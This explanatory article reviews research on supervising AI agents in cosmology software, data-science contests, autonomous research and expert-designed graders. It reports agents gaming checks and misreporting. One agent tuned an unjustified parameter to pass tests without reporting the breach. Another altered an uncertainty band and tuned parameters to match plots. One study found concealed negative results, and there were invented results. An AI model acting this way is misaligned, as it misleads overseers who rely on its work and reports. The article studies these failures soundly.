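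The agent replaced (1 + x) with (1 + αx) and tried values of α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.27, all nine spectra agreed with CLASS-PT to within 1%. Every test passed, and the agent saved the change. It did not report a breach of the ban on fudge factors, because it regarded α as a free parameter in an existing formula.

But the theory fixes α. In Kobayashi and Akitsu's version of the formula, the number in that position is exactly 1. Setting it to 0.27 changes the expression to about 1 − 0.73x for small x, which damps the ripples more strongly. This may be why the patch worked. The agent was still using direction-free damping in this part of the program, which was too weak along the line of sight, and the wrong value of α partly made up for this. The program was getting good results for the wrong reason, like the X-ray model that relied on chest drains.

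Nguyen asked what α corresponded to in the theory, or whether the agent had copied it from CLASS-PT. The agent said it came from neither. Nguyen then pointed out that this part of the calculation should use the same direction-dependent damping as the rest. The correction took three lines of code and came 50 minutes after the patch it replaced. All nine spectra passed without any tuned number.

Elsewhere in the paper, Nguyen attributes the discovery to a different check, in which setting α to 0 pushed the errors in the undistorted spectra above 1%. This showed that the good results depended on the value of α, but not that the value was illegitimate, since removing a valid term would also make the results worse. The check was useful because it drew attention to a number that needed a justification, but only someone who knew the theory, or could look it up, could see that there was none.

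The abstract gives yet another explanation, crediting three practices with catching what the oracle tests missed: testing at varied parameters, keeping a shared change log, and banning unphysical patches. The main text supports this only weakly. Tests at varied parameters had been running from the start, and Nguyen writes that they did not catch the patch. The log accurately recorded 33 sessions of work but did not reveal that the design was wrong. The agent had the ban in its instructions and introduced the patch anyway. The ban probably helped by giving Nguyen a reason to question α, but he had to enforce it himself.

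It is puzzling that the tests at varied parameters passed, because Nguyen also argues that α = 0.27 would give wrong predictions for any other cosmology. Perhaps the tests did not cover the quadrupoles, or the errors were within the tolerance. The patch was clearly unjustified, but Nguyen does not report how large the errors were at other settings, so the damage it would have done is unknown.

A better way to deal with a small disagreement between two programs is to trace its causes. In *The Redshift-Space Galaxy Power Spectrum at Two-Loop Order*, Philcox (2026) compared CLASS-PT, which he had helped to write, with a new and more complete calculation. With the same coefficients, the two differed by up to 4% in the quadrupole and hexadecapole. When he switched off the damping, they agreed to within 0.2%, so most of the difference had to come from how each program handled damping. He then gave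 the new program the same approximations as CLASS-PT, which reduced the gap to about 0.3%, and traced the rest to three smaller differences between the codes. Because every adjustment had a known cause, the final agreement was evidence that both programs worked as intended.

Philcox's comparison also reveals a limit of Nguyen's tests. CLASS-PT uses a direction-free approximation for the damping in part of its calculation. Scientists fitting the theory to data can usually absorb the resulting error into the free coefficients, so it may do little harm in practice. But a program that handled the damping more accurately could fail a test that requires it to match CLASS-PT to within 1%. An agent rewarded for passing that test would have an incentive to make its calculation less accurate.

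### When an agent should call its supervisor

In response to the lost sessions, Nguyen proposes that a human review the design after about 5 to 10 sessions without steady improvement in the main measure of success. He estimates that this would have caught the problem at around session 30 instead of session 56, but that assumes the reviewer would have recognised the cause. A software engineer might have seen that the agent was stuck and sent it the same general prompt that had already failed.

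One alternative is to let the agent decide when it needs help. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repairs with deliberate obstructions, such as a read-only folder. Without a dedicated way to ask for help, 34.0% of runs used all 80 steps allowed. Adding a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions for using it, cut this to 6.7%. The effect varied greatly between models, and one hardly used the tool. For that model, a separate program that watched for signs of a blockage and prompted a review worked better. With this program, the share of tasks solved once the obstruction was gone rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

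Locked folders, though, produce error messages that explain the problem, whereas Nguyen's agent saw only a series of wrong numbers that looked like evidence of bad coefficients. *HiL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, tests whether agents ask for help when a task's instructions are incomplete or contradictory. One common failure was to hold a false belief confidently and never notice that information was missing. Training made one model better at asking for help, and the gains carried over to other kinds of task. Until such training is reliable, it makes sense to count stalled sessions automatically, because a counter works even when the agent is sure it is on the right track.

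The counter would not have caught α = 0.27, because the patch looked like progress. To catch that kind of error, Nguyen proposes requiring the agent to state whether each new parameter corresponds to a quantity in the reference theory. The agent answered correctly once he asked, so this check would take little effort. He also suggests automatically setting each tuned coefficient to an extreme value and rerunning the tests before the agent can save its work. Both checks should cover every new number in the code, because if the agent decides which numbers count as tuned, it could overlook another parameter like α for the same reason it overlooked this one.

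Whoever receives the request also needs enough information to act on it. In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents nearly always named the obstacle, but 35.7% of their requests described only part of what they had done and checked. In a useful request about a problem like Nguyen's, the agent would have reported that every fix to one spectrum damaged another, which a physicist would have found more revealing than another list of failed coefficients.

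### How much one supervisor's record can show

The evidence comes from one project with one physicist, who also wrote the paper. His development log describes the fixes but does not record who proposed them, so he had to classify the events partly from memory, with the agent reviewing its own sessions. The full transcripts had been deleted by the time of the audit.

A second classification, based on the same log, matched the first on the level of help in 12 of the 15 rows. Most rows have the label "autonomous", so chance alone would produce agreement on about 65% of them, and Cohen's kappa is only roughly 0.43. Nguyen recommends publishing a supervision log with any scientific software that an agent helps to write. His own experience suggests that the log should record at the time who proposed each change.

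He also reports no case in which his intuition was wrong or less efficient than the agent's approach. He acknowledges that this is partly selection bias, because he stepped in only when the agent was stuck. Nobody recorded what he would have said about the agent's successful decisions, so we can't know how often his advice would have made them worse. The long wait before he named the damping problem might also count as an error of supervision.

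Another physicist's account shows that experts can miss serious mistakes. In *Vibe physics* (2026), Matthew Schwartz of Harvard University described supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation that he was confident he could do himself. The model adjusted parameters to make plots match, much as Nguyen's agent had done, and once altered the uncertainty band on a graph because the curve did not look smooth enough. The paper's central formula was also wrong because the model had copied it from a different physical system. Schwartz did not notice at first because the formula looked natural, and he then needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. He also had other language models check the work, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

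Nguyen could check his own mistakes against CLASS-PT, a safeguard most supervisors lack. If his idea about the damping had been wrong, the spectra would probably still have disagreed with CLASS-PT's. An expert working on a new result has no finished program to compare against, so a plausible mistake can go unnoticed for longer.

Nguyen concludes that the supervision mattered more than the model's ability in making the software trustworthy. His project shows that supervision was important, but not that it mattered more, because he never varied the model or the supervision while keeping the other the same. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) offers the closest comparison. Mishra-Sharma used Claude Opus 4.6 to build a related cosmology program, also with an oracle and a change log, but he was not an expert in the field. In a few days the program's main outputs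 came within 1% of its reference, although it was not accurate enough everywhere for serious use. For a while the agent tested it at only one set of parameters, and it spent hours on bugs that "a cosmologist would spot instantly". This fits Nguyen's view that an expert saves time, but the two programs were different, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much.

A newer model might have found the right design without help. Philcox used several later versions of Claude for his own calculation and still sent more than 8,000 prompts in about 50 sessions. But his problem was much harder, and a physicist may send many prompts because he wants control, whether or not the model needs guidance. Better retrieval of the relevant code is another possible remedy, though Nguyen doubts that it would have helped his agent, which had already found both versions of the calculation. He accepts that it might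 have led a different agent to the right one.

The best test would be to give a newer model the code as it stood after session 24, with no hint about the damping. This is possible because the project's history is public. But the finished code and Nguyen's explanation are public too, which makes the result harder to trust, since a model exposed to either could repeat the answer without working it out.

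## Data-science contests with and without human guidance

Nguyen never ran his project without a physicist, so nobody knows how far the agent would have got alone. A contest makes the comparison easier, because teams and unaided AI systems can attempt the same problems and be scored on the same scale. The *AgentDS Technical Report* describes a contest that researchers at the University of Minnesota ran in October 2025. For ten days, 29 teams with 80 members in total worked on 17 prediction problems, using any AI tools they liked. The organisers later gave the same problems to AI systems working alone, and the best would have finished ninth.

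### A contest designed to reward domain knowledge

The problems came from commerce, food production, healthcare, insurance, manufacturing and retail banking. Teams had to predict, for example, how long a food product would keep, whether a patient would return to hospital and which customers would default on a loan. Each problem had a main data table and other material such as photographs, customer reviews or PDF files.

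The organisers studied each industry, generated synthetic data with realistic relationships, and moved some of the information that determined the answer from the main table to the other files. They then checked that a standard method using only the table did badly. Because they built the contest to reward domain knowledge, it cannot show how often such knowledge matters in ordinary data.

Each team received a score for its rank on each problem. If n teams entered and a team came in position r, it scored

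(n + 1 − r) / n

so third place out of 20 earned 0.90. A team that skipped a problem got zero for it. The overall score was the average within each industry, averaged again across the six industries.

### Where the unaided systems finished

Five language models each got a single prompt per problem, with the task description and a sample of the data, and had to reply with a complete program. The researchers fixed only errors that stopped a program from running. Three agents, all using Claude Opus 4.7, could also run their code, look at the results and revise the code for up to ten minutes per problem.

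| Entrant | Method | Overall score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human team | People using AI | 0.860 | 1 |
| MorphMind | Agent | 0.510 | 9 |
| Claude Code | Agent | 0.458 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Single prompt | 0.415 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Single prompt | 0.391 | 11 |
| Julius AI | Agent | 0.382 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Single prompt | 0.325 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Single prompt | 0.216 | 14 |
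| GPT-4o | Single prompt | 0.183 | 14 |
| Median human team | People using AI | 0.156 | 15 |

Some systems share a rank because the researchers compared each one separately with the human teams.

Ninth place makes MorphMind, the best agent, look stronger than it was. A team that entered every problem and always finished in the middle would score about 0.5, so the median of 0.156 must reflect how many problems teams skipped. MorphMind entered every problem and did roughly as well as an average entrant. Two of the report's authors disclose that they are affiliated with the company that makes MorphMind. This affiliation matters more for the comparison between agents than for the comparison with people.

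The gap between MorphMind and the best team is large, but the conditions were very different. The team had ten days and up to 100 submissions per problem, while an agent that used all its time on all 17 problems worked for less than three hours in total. The comparison favoured the unaided systems in one respect, because most of them used models from 2026, which did not exist when the teams competed.

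Results also varied widely between problems. GPT-5.5's single program for predicting shelf life scored 0.933, close to the best human entries, but the model averaged 0.04 on the two problems with PDF files.

### What people contributed

In the healthcare problems, several contestants compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges and measured how stable the readings were over time. A program given only the number 110 for a resting heart rate needs many examples to learn that this is high for an adult, whereas a column marking the reading as above normal provides that information directly. Other contestants added business rules, such as credit-risk thresholds and conditions on the number of inquiries (presumably how often lenders had checked a customer's credit record).

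According to the report, some of these features reflected clinical protocols that nobody could infer from the data. That may be true, but a language model's training data almost certainly included the normal range for heart rate. The unaided systems may have had much of the relevant knowledge but not applied it without instructions.

Contestants also rejected pipelines that AI systems proposed. Some found that several leading models kept suggesting complicated sets of features that lowered the validation score, so they began forming their own hypotheses first and using the agent only to implement them. Another team reached a similar conclusion after attempting all 17 problems. A third team gave up on autonomous agents because they needed too much prompting and cost too much to run.

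The contestants' advantage was that they had something better to try next. An agent could also have rejected the bad pipelines, since their poor performance was already clear from the validation score. The Aachen agent that built X-ray models, for example, reversed any change that failed to improve its score.

Contestants sometimes chose a model with a slightly lower validation score because a gap between validation and test scores suggested that the higher-scoring model was overfitting. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of the available data that would not appear in new data.

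### Why the top validation score can mislead

Suppose a hospital has 100 validation cases and an agent tries 50 versions of a model. All 50 are equally good and would be right about 80% of new patients. Their validation scores will still differ by luck, with a standard deviation of

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04

or four percentage points. With 50 attempts, the highest score will typically be about 88%.

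A clinician now proposes a simpler model based on normal ranges. It would be right for about 84% of new patients, and it also scores 84% on the validation cases. Choosing the top score means choosing the luckiest of the agent's versions, which would make about 40 more mistakes per 1,000 patients than the clinician's model. The chance that at least one of the agent's 50 versions would outscore the clinician's model by luck is about 99.9%.

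This calculation assumes that the versions make mistakes independently. Real versions of a model share many mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller. It also shrinks with more validation data. With 10,000 cases, the luckiest version would score only about 81%, and the clinician's model would score higher.

The Aachen agent's improvement loop is open to the same problem, and so were the AgentDS teams. The contest server returned a score on the hidden test data after each submission, so a team that submitted 100 times could benefit from luck on the test set itself.

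In practice nobody knows the true accuracies, so a developer has to check how many versions were tried, how many cases there were, and whether the result holds on fresh data. A statistician with no medical training could do this and spot the danger, though a clinician can add a reason to expect the simpler model to work elsewhere.

### Domain knowledge or skill at machine learning

AgentDS does not separate these two kinds of expertise. It attributes the human advantage to data scientists, some of whom used medical or financial knowledge, and does not compare clinicians with contestants who had looked up a normal range. The contestants also chose to take part, and only 80 of the more than 400 people who registered were on teams that made a successful submission, so those who finished were probably unusually keen or skilled.

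The explanations of why people did better come mainly from the teams' own reports and code. A team may believe that a credit rule won it a place when most of the gain came from something else. Testing this would mean removing the rule and scoring the model again. The report also concludes that people and AI together outperform either alone, but the contest had no group working without AI, so it could not test whether the combination outperforms people alone.

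One contest suggests that an experienced data-science competitor can add a lot by guiding language models, even without expertise in the contest's subject. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* (2026) describes a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, to predict which customers would leave a telephone company. Chris Deotte of NVIDIA guided three language models through 850 experiments and won with a combination of 150 models. NVIDIA says his guidance followed a general routine of exploring the data, building simple models, creating features and combining the best results. This is only one win, and NVIDIA, which reported it, sells hardware for such work.

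It is also unclear how much people guided a winning entry in a cosmology contest held for the NeurIPS 2025 conference. *Competing with AI Scientists* describes the entry as "fully agent-driven", although its abstract also mentions a human in the loop. The Kavli Institute for Cosmology in Cambridge, which had researchers on the team, attributes the success to an agent system that people steered. Most of the team were students, and they beat many specialists in the field.

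### Agents that win medals alone

Other results are much more favourable to unaided agents. MLE-bench compares agents with the original human competitors in 75 past Kaggle contests. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of contests in which the best system earned a medal rose from 17% in late 2024 to over 60% in early 2026.

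*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on a 22-contest subset, with up to 12 hours per contest. GPT-5.6 Sol reached medal standard in 77.3% of attempts and beat the median human score in 90.9%. A much smaller model started at 37.9% and reached 72.7% after further training on other tasks, including old contests. Part of that training rewarded the model after each experiment, mostly based on the medal its result would have earned. The agent also had a tool for discarding a candidate whose validation score seemed inflated, so some of the caution that AgentDS contestants showed may not require a person.

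The time limit, which was 12 hours rather than ten minutes, may explain much of the difference from AgentDS. The tasks also differ, because the AgentDS organisers designed new problems on which standard methods would fail, while winning solutions to old Kaggle contests are often public. Du and colleagues excluded contests that overlapped with the test from their training data, but the underlying model could already have been trained on text about them. Rerunning the AgentDS problems with a 12-hour limit would help to show how much of the human lead was due to time.

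Sakana AI reports that its agent won a live programming contest against 804 people, using about $1,300 of computing. Copying an old solution was not possible. The task was optimisation, not learning from data, so the result is only indirect evidence about building models.

An agent can also draw on human expertise in written form. Jin and colleagues had an agent read winning solutions and explanations from 148 Kaggle contests and turn them into advice. They then tested another agent on 12 different contests, after excluding any source that a test contest could have influenced, such as a later edition that reused the test contest's winning code. When the agent could look up the advice, its normalised score rose by 123.9%. It improved on all 12 contests, and significantly on 11. In an energy-forecasting contest, every run with advice beat the best run without it, even though none of the related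 source contests was about energy.

The agent benefited from human expertise without human supervision. But that expertise was in winning contests, and the experts had already published what they knew. Hospital staff may never have written down why they distrust one of their own measurements.

Written advice may also leave some habits unchanged. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 430 human work histories with those of two agent systems on the same seven Kaggle contests. People changed direction, for instance by replacing the type of model or the method of validation, in 25% of their edits. One agent system did so in 9% and the other in 58%, but the second gained nothing on average from changing direction so often. The best human competitors returned to an earlier approach in 9% of the versions where this was possible, and most of those returns ended in a better score, but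 the agents almost never went back.

A short planning prompt based on human practice improved the first system's scores in some contests, but the system still divided its effort differently from a person. Both systems used a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, and a stronger model might behave differently. Still, the pattern is similar to what Nguyen's agent did when it spent 33 sessions repairing the wrong design.

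### Research questions without a score to improve

Agents in a contest are told what to improve, but those in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) had to decide for themselves what would count as progress. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent using Claude Opus 4.8, and asked the original authors to review the results. One question was whether developers could control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors.

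The agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Most collaborators the researchers surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with ideas similar to the original authors', then abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on the detector ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked for could not work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

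An AI reviewer had raised much the same objection. The agents sent their drafts to automated reviewers many times, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing a better experiment. The automated reviews listed serious faults beside many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. A human supervisor might have helped most by telling the agents which criticism mattered.

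The results call for caution because the study covers only two papers, and the reviewers had spent months on their own answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent system. This setup found a more realistic dataset but otherwise failed in similar ways, and it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days. The researchers plan to test more papers with newer models.

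Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by the agents to hide or misrepresent results. But *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of 100 research tasks, reports overclaiming with concealed negative results in 78.1% of its analyses, and circular validation or reliance on shortcuts in 69.0%. Part of the difference may come from supervision within the system, because Kirgis and colleagues had told the main agent to check its assistants' work. That agent caught five cases in which an assistant had invented or misreported a result.

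Neither study measures what an expert's guidance would have added, because no expert guided the agents while they worked. Kirgis and colleagues could test this by running each question twice and letting the original author comment on one run on the second day. The author would have to not reveal the answer, but could still say that the data were too artificial or that six failed attempts did not settle the question.

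## Expert standards turned into an automated grader

No expert can read the millions of answers that chatbots give each day, so some developers write down how experts judge an answer and have a program apply those standards. This program, called an automated judge, is usually a language model that scores another system's answers. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe how they built judges for AI answers about news and politics. All five authors are affiliated with Forum AI, which builds such judges, so they have an interest in the method's success.

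### From interviews to written standards

The team began by interviewing senior practitioners from fields such as journalism, intelligence analysis, law and economics. People often can't state the rules they follow, so the interviewers showed the practitioners AI-written answers and asked what they had noticed, how the answers compared, and what would have changed their judgement. The experts differed in emphasis but tended to work in the same order. They first decided what kind of answer the question called for, then looked at how the answer handled the question's assumptions, checked for signs of quality specific to the field, and finally judged the answer as a whole.

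A small internal group turned the transcripts into standards. The standard for source quality classifies each cited source as primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal. It also flags state-controlled outlets, such as RT and Xinhua, but not publicly funded broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC. A formula combines these labels into a score from 0 to 100 for the whole answer.

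The neutrality standard is a flowchart, because the right behaviour depends on the question. If a user asks for the best case for a wealth tax, a one-sided answer passes and a refusal fails. If a question contains a false premise, the answer must correct it without overcorrecting. The flowchart ends in a pass or a fail, and a second flowchart sorts the failed answers by political lean. Goldfarb and colleagues do not claim these are the best definitions of neutrality. They also have a standard for factual accuracy but left its results for later work.

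A second group of experts, most of whom had not helped write the standards, then labelled a set of answers. This separation is a useful test, because people who write a rule already know what they meant by it. For each standard, two experts labelled the same items independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. If the same disagreement kept coming up, the team revised the standard's wording. Under the method, cases in which competent people differ for deeper reasons go to a larger group, which takes a majority vote if it cannot agree. In the published tests, though, the reference labels came mainly from two labellers and a senior expert.

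The engineers then tuned the judge by running it on a validation set of labelled items, finding the standards on which it agreed least with the experts, revising the judge and testing it again. A person reviewed each round. They would stop when agreement no longer improved or had reached the level at which the experts agreed with each other. The standards stayed fixed during this stage, so nobody could redefine neutrality to suit the judge.

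### How well the judge matched the experts

Goldfarb and colleagues measured agreement between the two experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. They scored the judge with F1. If P is precision and R is recall (the share of true cases that the judge flags), then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For example, if there are 24 sources to find and a judge flags 20, 18 of them correctly, its precision is 0.90 (18/20), its recall is 0.75 (18/24) and its F1 is 0.82. When there are several categories, each has its own F1, and the overall score is an average. A weighted average gives common categories more influence, while a macro average counts every category equally.

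| Standard | Test items | Alpha between experts (95% interval) | Judge's F1, weighted | Judge's F1, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 146 | 0.83 (0.76–0.89) | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| State-controlled or not | 147 | 0.69 (0.52–0.83) | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Neutral or not | 159 | 0.72 (0.60–0.83) | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Political lean | 99 | 0.65 (0.51–0.78) | 0.79 | 0.73 |

For source quality, the abstract reports an alpha of 0.83 for the type of source and 0.69 for the state-controlled flag. The corresponding F1 scores are 0.81 and 0.97. They are weighted, which makes the results look slightly better.

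The team set a minimum alpha of 0.67. Agreement was clearly above the minimum for type of source and only narrowly above it for state control and neutrality, where the intervals extend well below it. Agreement on political lean was below the minimum.

The judge has a high F1 for state control, but it seems to have missed about one in six of the state-controlled sources. This estimate is inferred from the published precision and recall, which would fit 4 misses out of 25 and no false positives. Most sources are not state-controlled, and the judge handled those well.

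Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that the judge matches the experts about as well as the experts match each other. Alpha and F1 are different measures, so this is hard to check directly, but a rough conversion is possible for neutrality. The judge gave the same verdict as the reference standard on 86% of the 159 answers. About 100 of those answers had failed, so chance alone would produce about 53% agreement. The judge's kappa is therefore roughly 0.70, close to the experts' alpha of 0.72, which supports the claim.

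Whenever the two experts disagreed, however, the final verdict in the reference standard matched one of them. An alpha of 0.72 implies that they agreed on about 87% of the answers, so on average each matched the final verdict about 93% of the time. The judge was less reliable than an expert by this measure, but the comparison favours the experts because the final verdicts were based on their labels.

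### Judges built without the experts

To find out whether the experts were necessary, Goldfarb and colleagues asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to build their own judges of source quality. Each agent received a short description of the task and examples of questions, answers and citations, but no expert labels. It could revise its judge once. The team then compared the judges' results with the experts' labels. For two of the measures, they used correlations between rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

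| Measure | Expert-guided judge | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking individual sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Identifying bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking whole answers (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average error in an answer's score (lower is better) | 12.8 | 28.9 | 27.6 |

The expert-guided judge also used Claude Code, so its large lead over Claude Code alone probably came from the guidance. But the experts themselves decided what counted as a bad source: any that was commercial, informal, state-controlled or used outside its main area of competence. An agent might reasonably accept a company's website as evidence of the company's prices, but it would lose marks for this.

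The comparison therefore shows that a coding agent cannot guess this panel's standard from a short description. Goldfarb and colleagues go further and claim that prompt engineering alone cannot replace encoding expert reasoning. To test that claim, they would need to give an agent the written standards without the tuning, or the labels without the standards. If the agent did well with only the written standards, most of the experts' contribution would be in a text that anyone could copy. The team calls the comparison preliminary and plans to test the parts of the expert input separately.

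Even the expert-guided judge was much better at assessing individual sources than at ranking whole answers, where its correlation with the experts was only 0.37. Developers should not rely heavily on it to decide which of two answers has better sources. Average scores over thousands of answers may be more dependable, as long as the judge's errors do not all favour the same chatbot.

### HealthBench and its successor

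The best-known grader of this kind, HealthBench, involved far more experts. OpenAI released it in 2025 to test AI answers to health questions. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion describes something a response should contain or avoid, and a language model, GPT-4.1, checks whether the response meets it.

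*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the data OpenAI used to check this grader. In that check, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, usually two per case. OpenAI reported agreement of 55% to 75% both among the physicians and between the physicians and the grader. The grader's macro F1 was 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews, repeated the check on a sample and obtained 0.707.

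Borgohain and Mariathas count disagreement between physicians in 22.5% of cases, which would mean agreement of about 78%. OpenAI's lower range presumably comes from a different calculation. Because 77% of all verdicts were that the response met the criterion, two physicians guessing at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Agreement of 78% therefore gives a kappa of only a little under 0.4. Agreeing with physicians as well as they agree with each other is not a very demanding standard for a grader.

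Unusually strict or lenient doctors accounted for little of the disagreement. Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers barely changed the rate of disagreement. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation lacked important information, but genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Test writers could therefore reduce some disagreement by supplying the missing facts, but most of it varied from case to case in ways that none of the researchers' measures explained.

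Narrower questions may also help. *RubricsTree* (2026) reports that an automated judge of health advice agreed much better with experts when it answered a series of yes-or-no questions than when it applied broad principles (Cohen's kappa of 0.79 versus 0.43). The six experts in this comparison were separate from those who had curated the criteria.

OpenAI's check covered only 34 criteria, each used in many conversations. Physicians wrote most of the others for one specific conversation each, including 85% of the criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* applied to Google's summaries. The grader may handle these equally well, but the published agreement figures do not establish this. *GAPS* (2025) also criticises HealthBench's criteria for lacking a transparent reason for ranking one point above another and a formal link to medical evidence. It generates criteria from clinical guidelines instead,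 which makes them easier to trace, although experts write the guidelines too.

A grader can also have biases that do not average out over many cases. A physician's errors tend to balance if they are too generous on one case and too harsh on the next, but a program that scores long answers too highly makes the same error every time. For this reason, HealthBench Professional, the successor to HealthBench, adjusts its scores for length. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), it contains 525 cases based on clinicians' professional questions, each with its own criteria from physicians.

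Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that OpenAI says physicians reviewed the new test in several stages. The company's product for clinicians scored higher on this test than physicians who had unlimited time and web access. Goldfarb and colleagues object to this arrangement, in which a company designs the test, runs it and sells the product that wins, and they compare it to a company auditing its own accounts.

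OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes another comparison, in which a separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by physicians. This evidence does not depend on an automated grader, although OpenAI organised the study and reported the result.

### The case for setting the standard in advance

In *ProofAgent Harness*, Bousetouane (2026) proposes a role for experts called "human-on-the-bridge". The expert decides what a test should cover, sets the priorities and scoring rules, and adds difficult situations specific to the field. Software then runs the test without the expert. It puts an AI agent through long conversations designed to provoke mistakes, and several language-model "jurors" with different perspectives score the transcripts. If the jurors disagree too much, they vote again. The report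 links each finding to the part of the conversation that supports it. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which makes the software.

His main argument is that expert review of every response is too slow, expensive and inconsistent to repeat for each new version of an agent. In the study of Google's summaries, for example, researchers had GPT-4.1 apply 41,180 criteria to 3,474 summaries. At one minute per criterion, a doctor would need about 690 hours, or four months of full-time work. Having experts set the standard once makes such a study affordable and lets others repeat it. It also keeps experts involved where a development team might otherwise replace them entirely with a language model, as some do to save time.

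An older argument for writing judgement down comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl and later researchers, who found that simple rules often predict outcomes better than clinicians' unstructured judgement. Goldfarb and colleagues infer that expertise is most reliable when people turn it into explicit procedures. However, Kahneman and Klein, whom they also cite, concluded that expert intuition is trustworthy only when the subject has regular patterns and the expert has practised with feedback. A political editor rarely gets feedback on an article's neutrality as clear as the feedback a doctor often gets on a diagnosis, so a careful procedure could still encode poor judgement.

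The proposal also gives experts less power than the word "bridge" suggests. It falls short of human oversight because an expert who sets up a test and leaves cannot monitor the agent, intervene or stop it, during the test or once the agent is in use. The power to act on the results belongs to whoever reads the report and decides whether to release the agent. Bousetouane partly accepts this, since he wants experts to validate sensitive cases as well as design the test.

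### Repeated errors and unfamiliar failures

A mistake in a standard carries over to every case an automated judge grades, just as an expert's habits carry over to a model trained on their labels. The judge's own blind spots repeat too. Suppose the state-controlled sources that Forum AI's judge missed all came from one outlet. The judge would then accept that outlet every time a chatbot cited it, and nobody could tell from the scores that there was a problem.

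An error in the standard does more damage when developers use the standard for training as well as testing. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) describes recent work that rewards models for meeting written criteria, with substantial gains on HealthBench. If a criterion is wrong, training will push the model towards the wrong behaviour, and its score will improve on a test based on the same criterion.

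A fixed standard can also miss problems that nobody anticipated. For example, a chatbot might start attributing invented claims to real articles in respected newspapers. The source-quality judge would pass the answer because it cites a journalistic source, and the neutrality judge might rate it as balanced. Goldfarb and colleagues plan to check facts separately, but the grader could still miss other kinds of failure that none of its standards cover.

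They plan to keep about 65% of the test questions unchanged, so results stay comparable over time, and to replace the rest as the news changes. New questions can reveal new failures only if the standards already describe those failures. OpenAI's physicians do more to keep the criteria up to date. By June 2026 they had reviewed more than 700,000 sample responses, and the company turns their feedback into new criteria. But each change to the criteria makes it harder to tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or a different test.

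A cheaper safeguard would be for experts to read a random sample of answers without using the standard and report anything that seems wrong. If a new failure affected 2% of answers, a sample of 50 would have a 64% chance of including at least one example, and a sample of 200 a 98% chance. The experts would still have to recognise the failure, but they would not be limited to criteria from the previous year.

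### Errors in an expert-written mathematics test

Mathematics may not be safe from these problems, even though a correct answer does not depend on anyone's opinion. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of original problems written by expert mathematicians, which can take a specialist hours or days to solve. The Decoder reported at the launch that other experts had checked each problem for accuracy before it was added.

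In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a thorough human review, the corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) says that it addressed errors in 42% of problems, with 135 of the original 350 corrected and 12 removed. Errors were nearly as common in the most difficult group, where 19 of the 50 problems were changed.

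Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. All scores rose on the corrected version, which suggests that the old one had marked some correct answers as wrong. If every error had made the stored answer wrong, a perfect solver could have scored only 58%. The ranking of the models stayed similar, so the faulty test had been a reasonable guide to which model was better, but it had understated how much mathematics the models could do.

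The errors probably lasted longer because Epoch keeps nearly all the problems private. Forum AI does the same with its test questions, with good reason, since developers could otherwise train their models on them. But secrecy also means few outsiders can find mistakes. AI helped find the experts' errors in Epoch's problems, and people then had to decide which of its objections were right.

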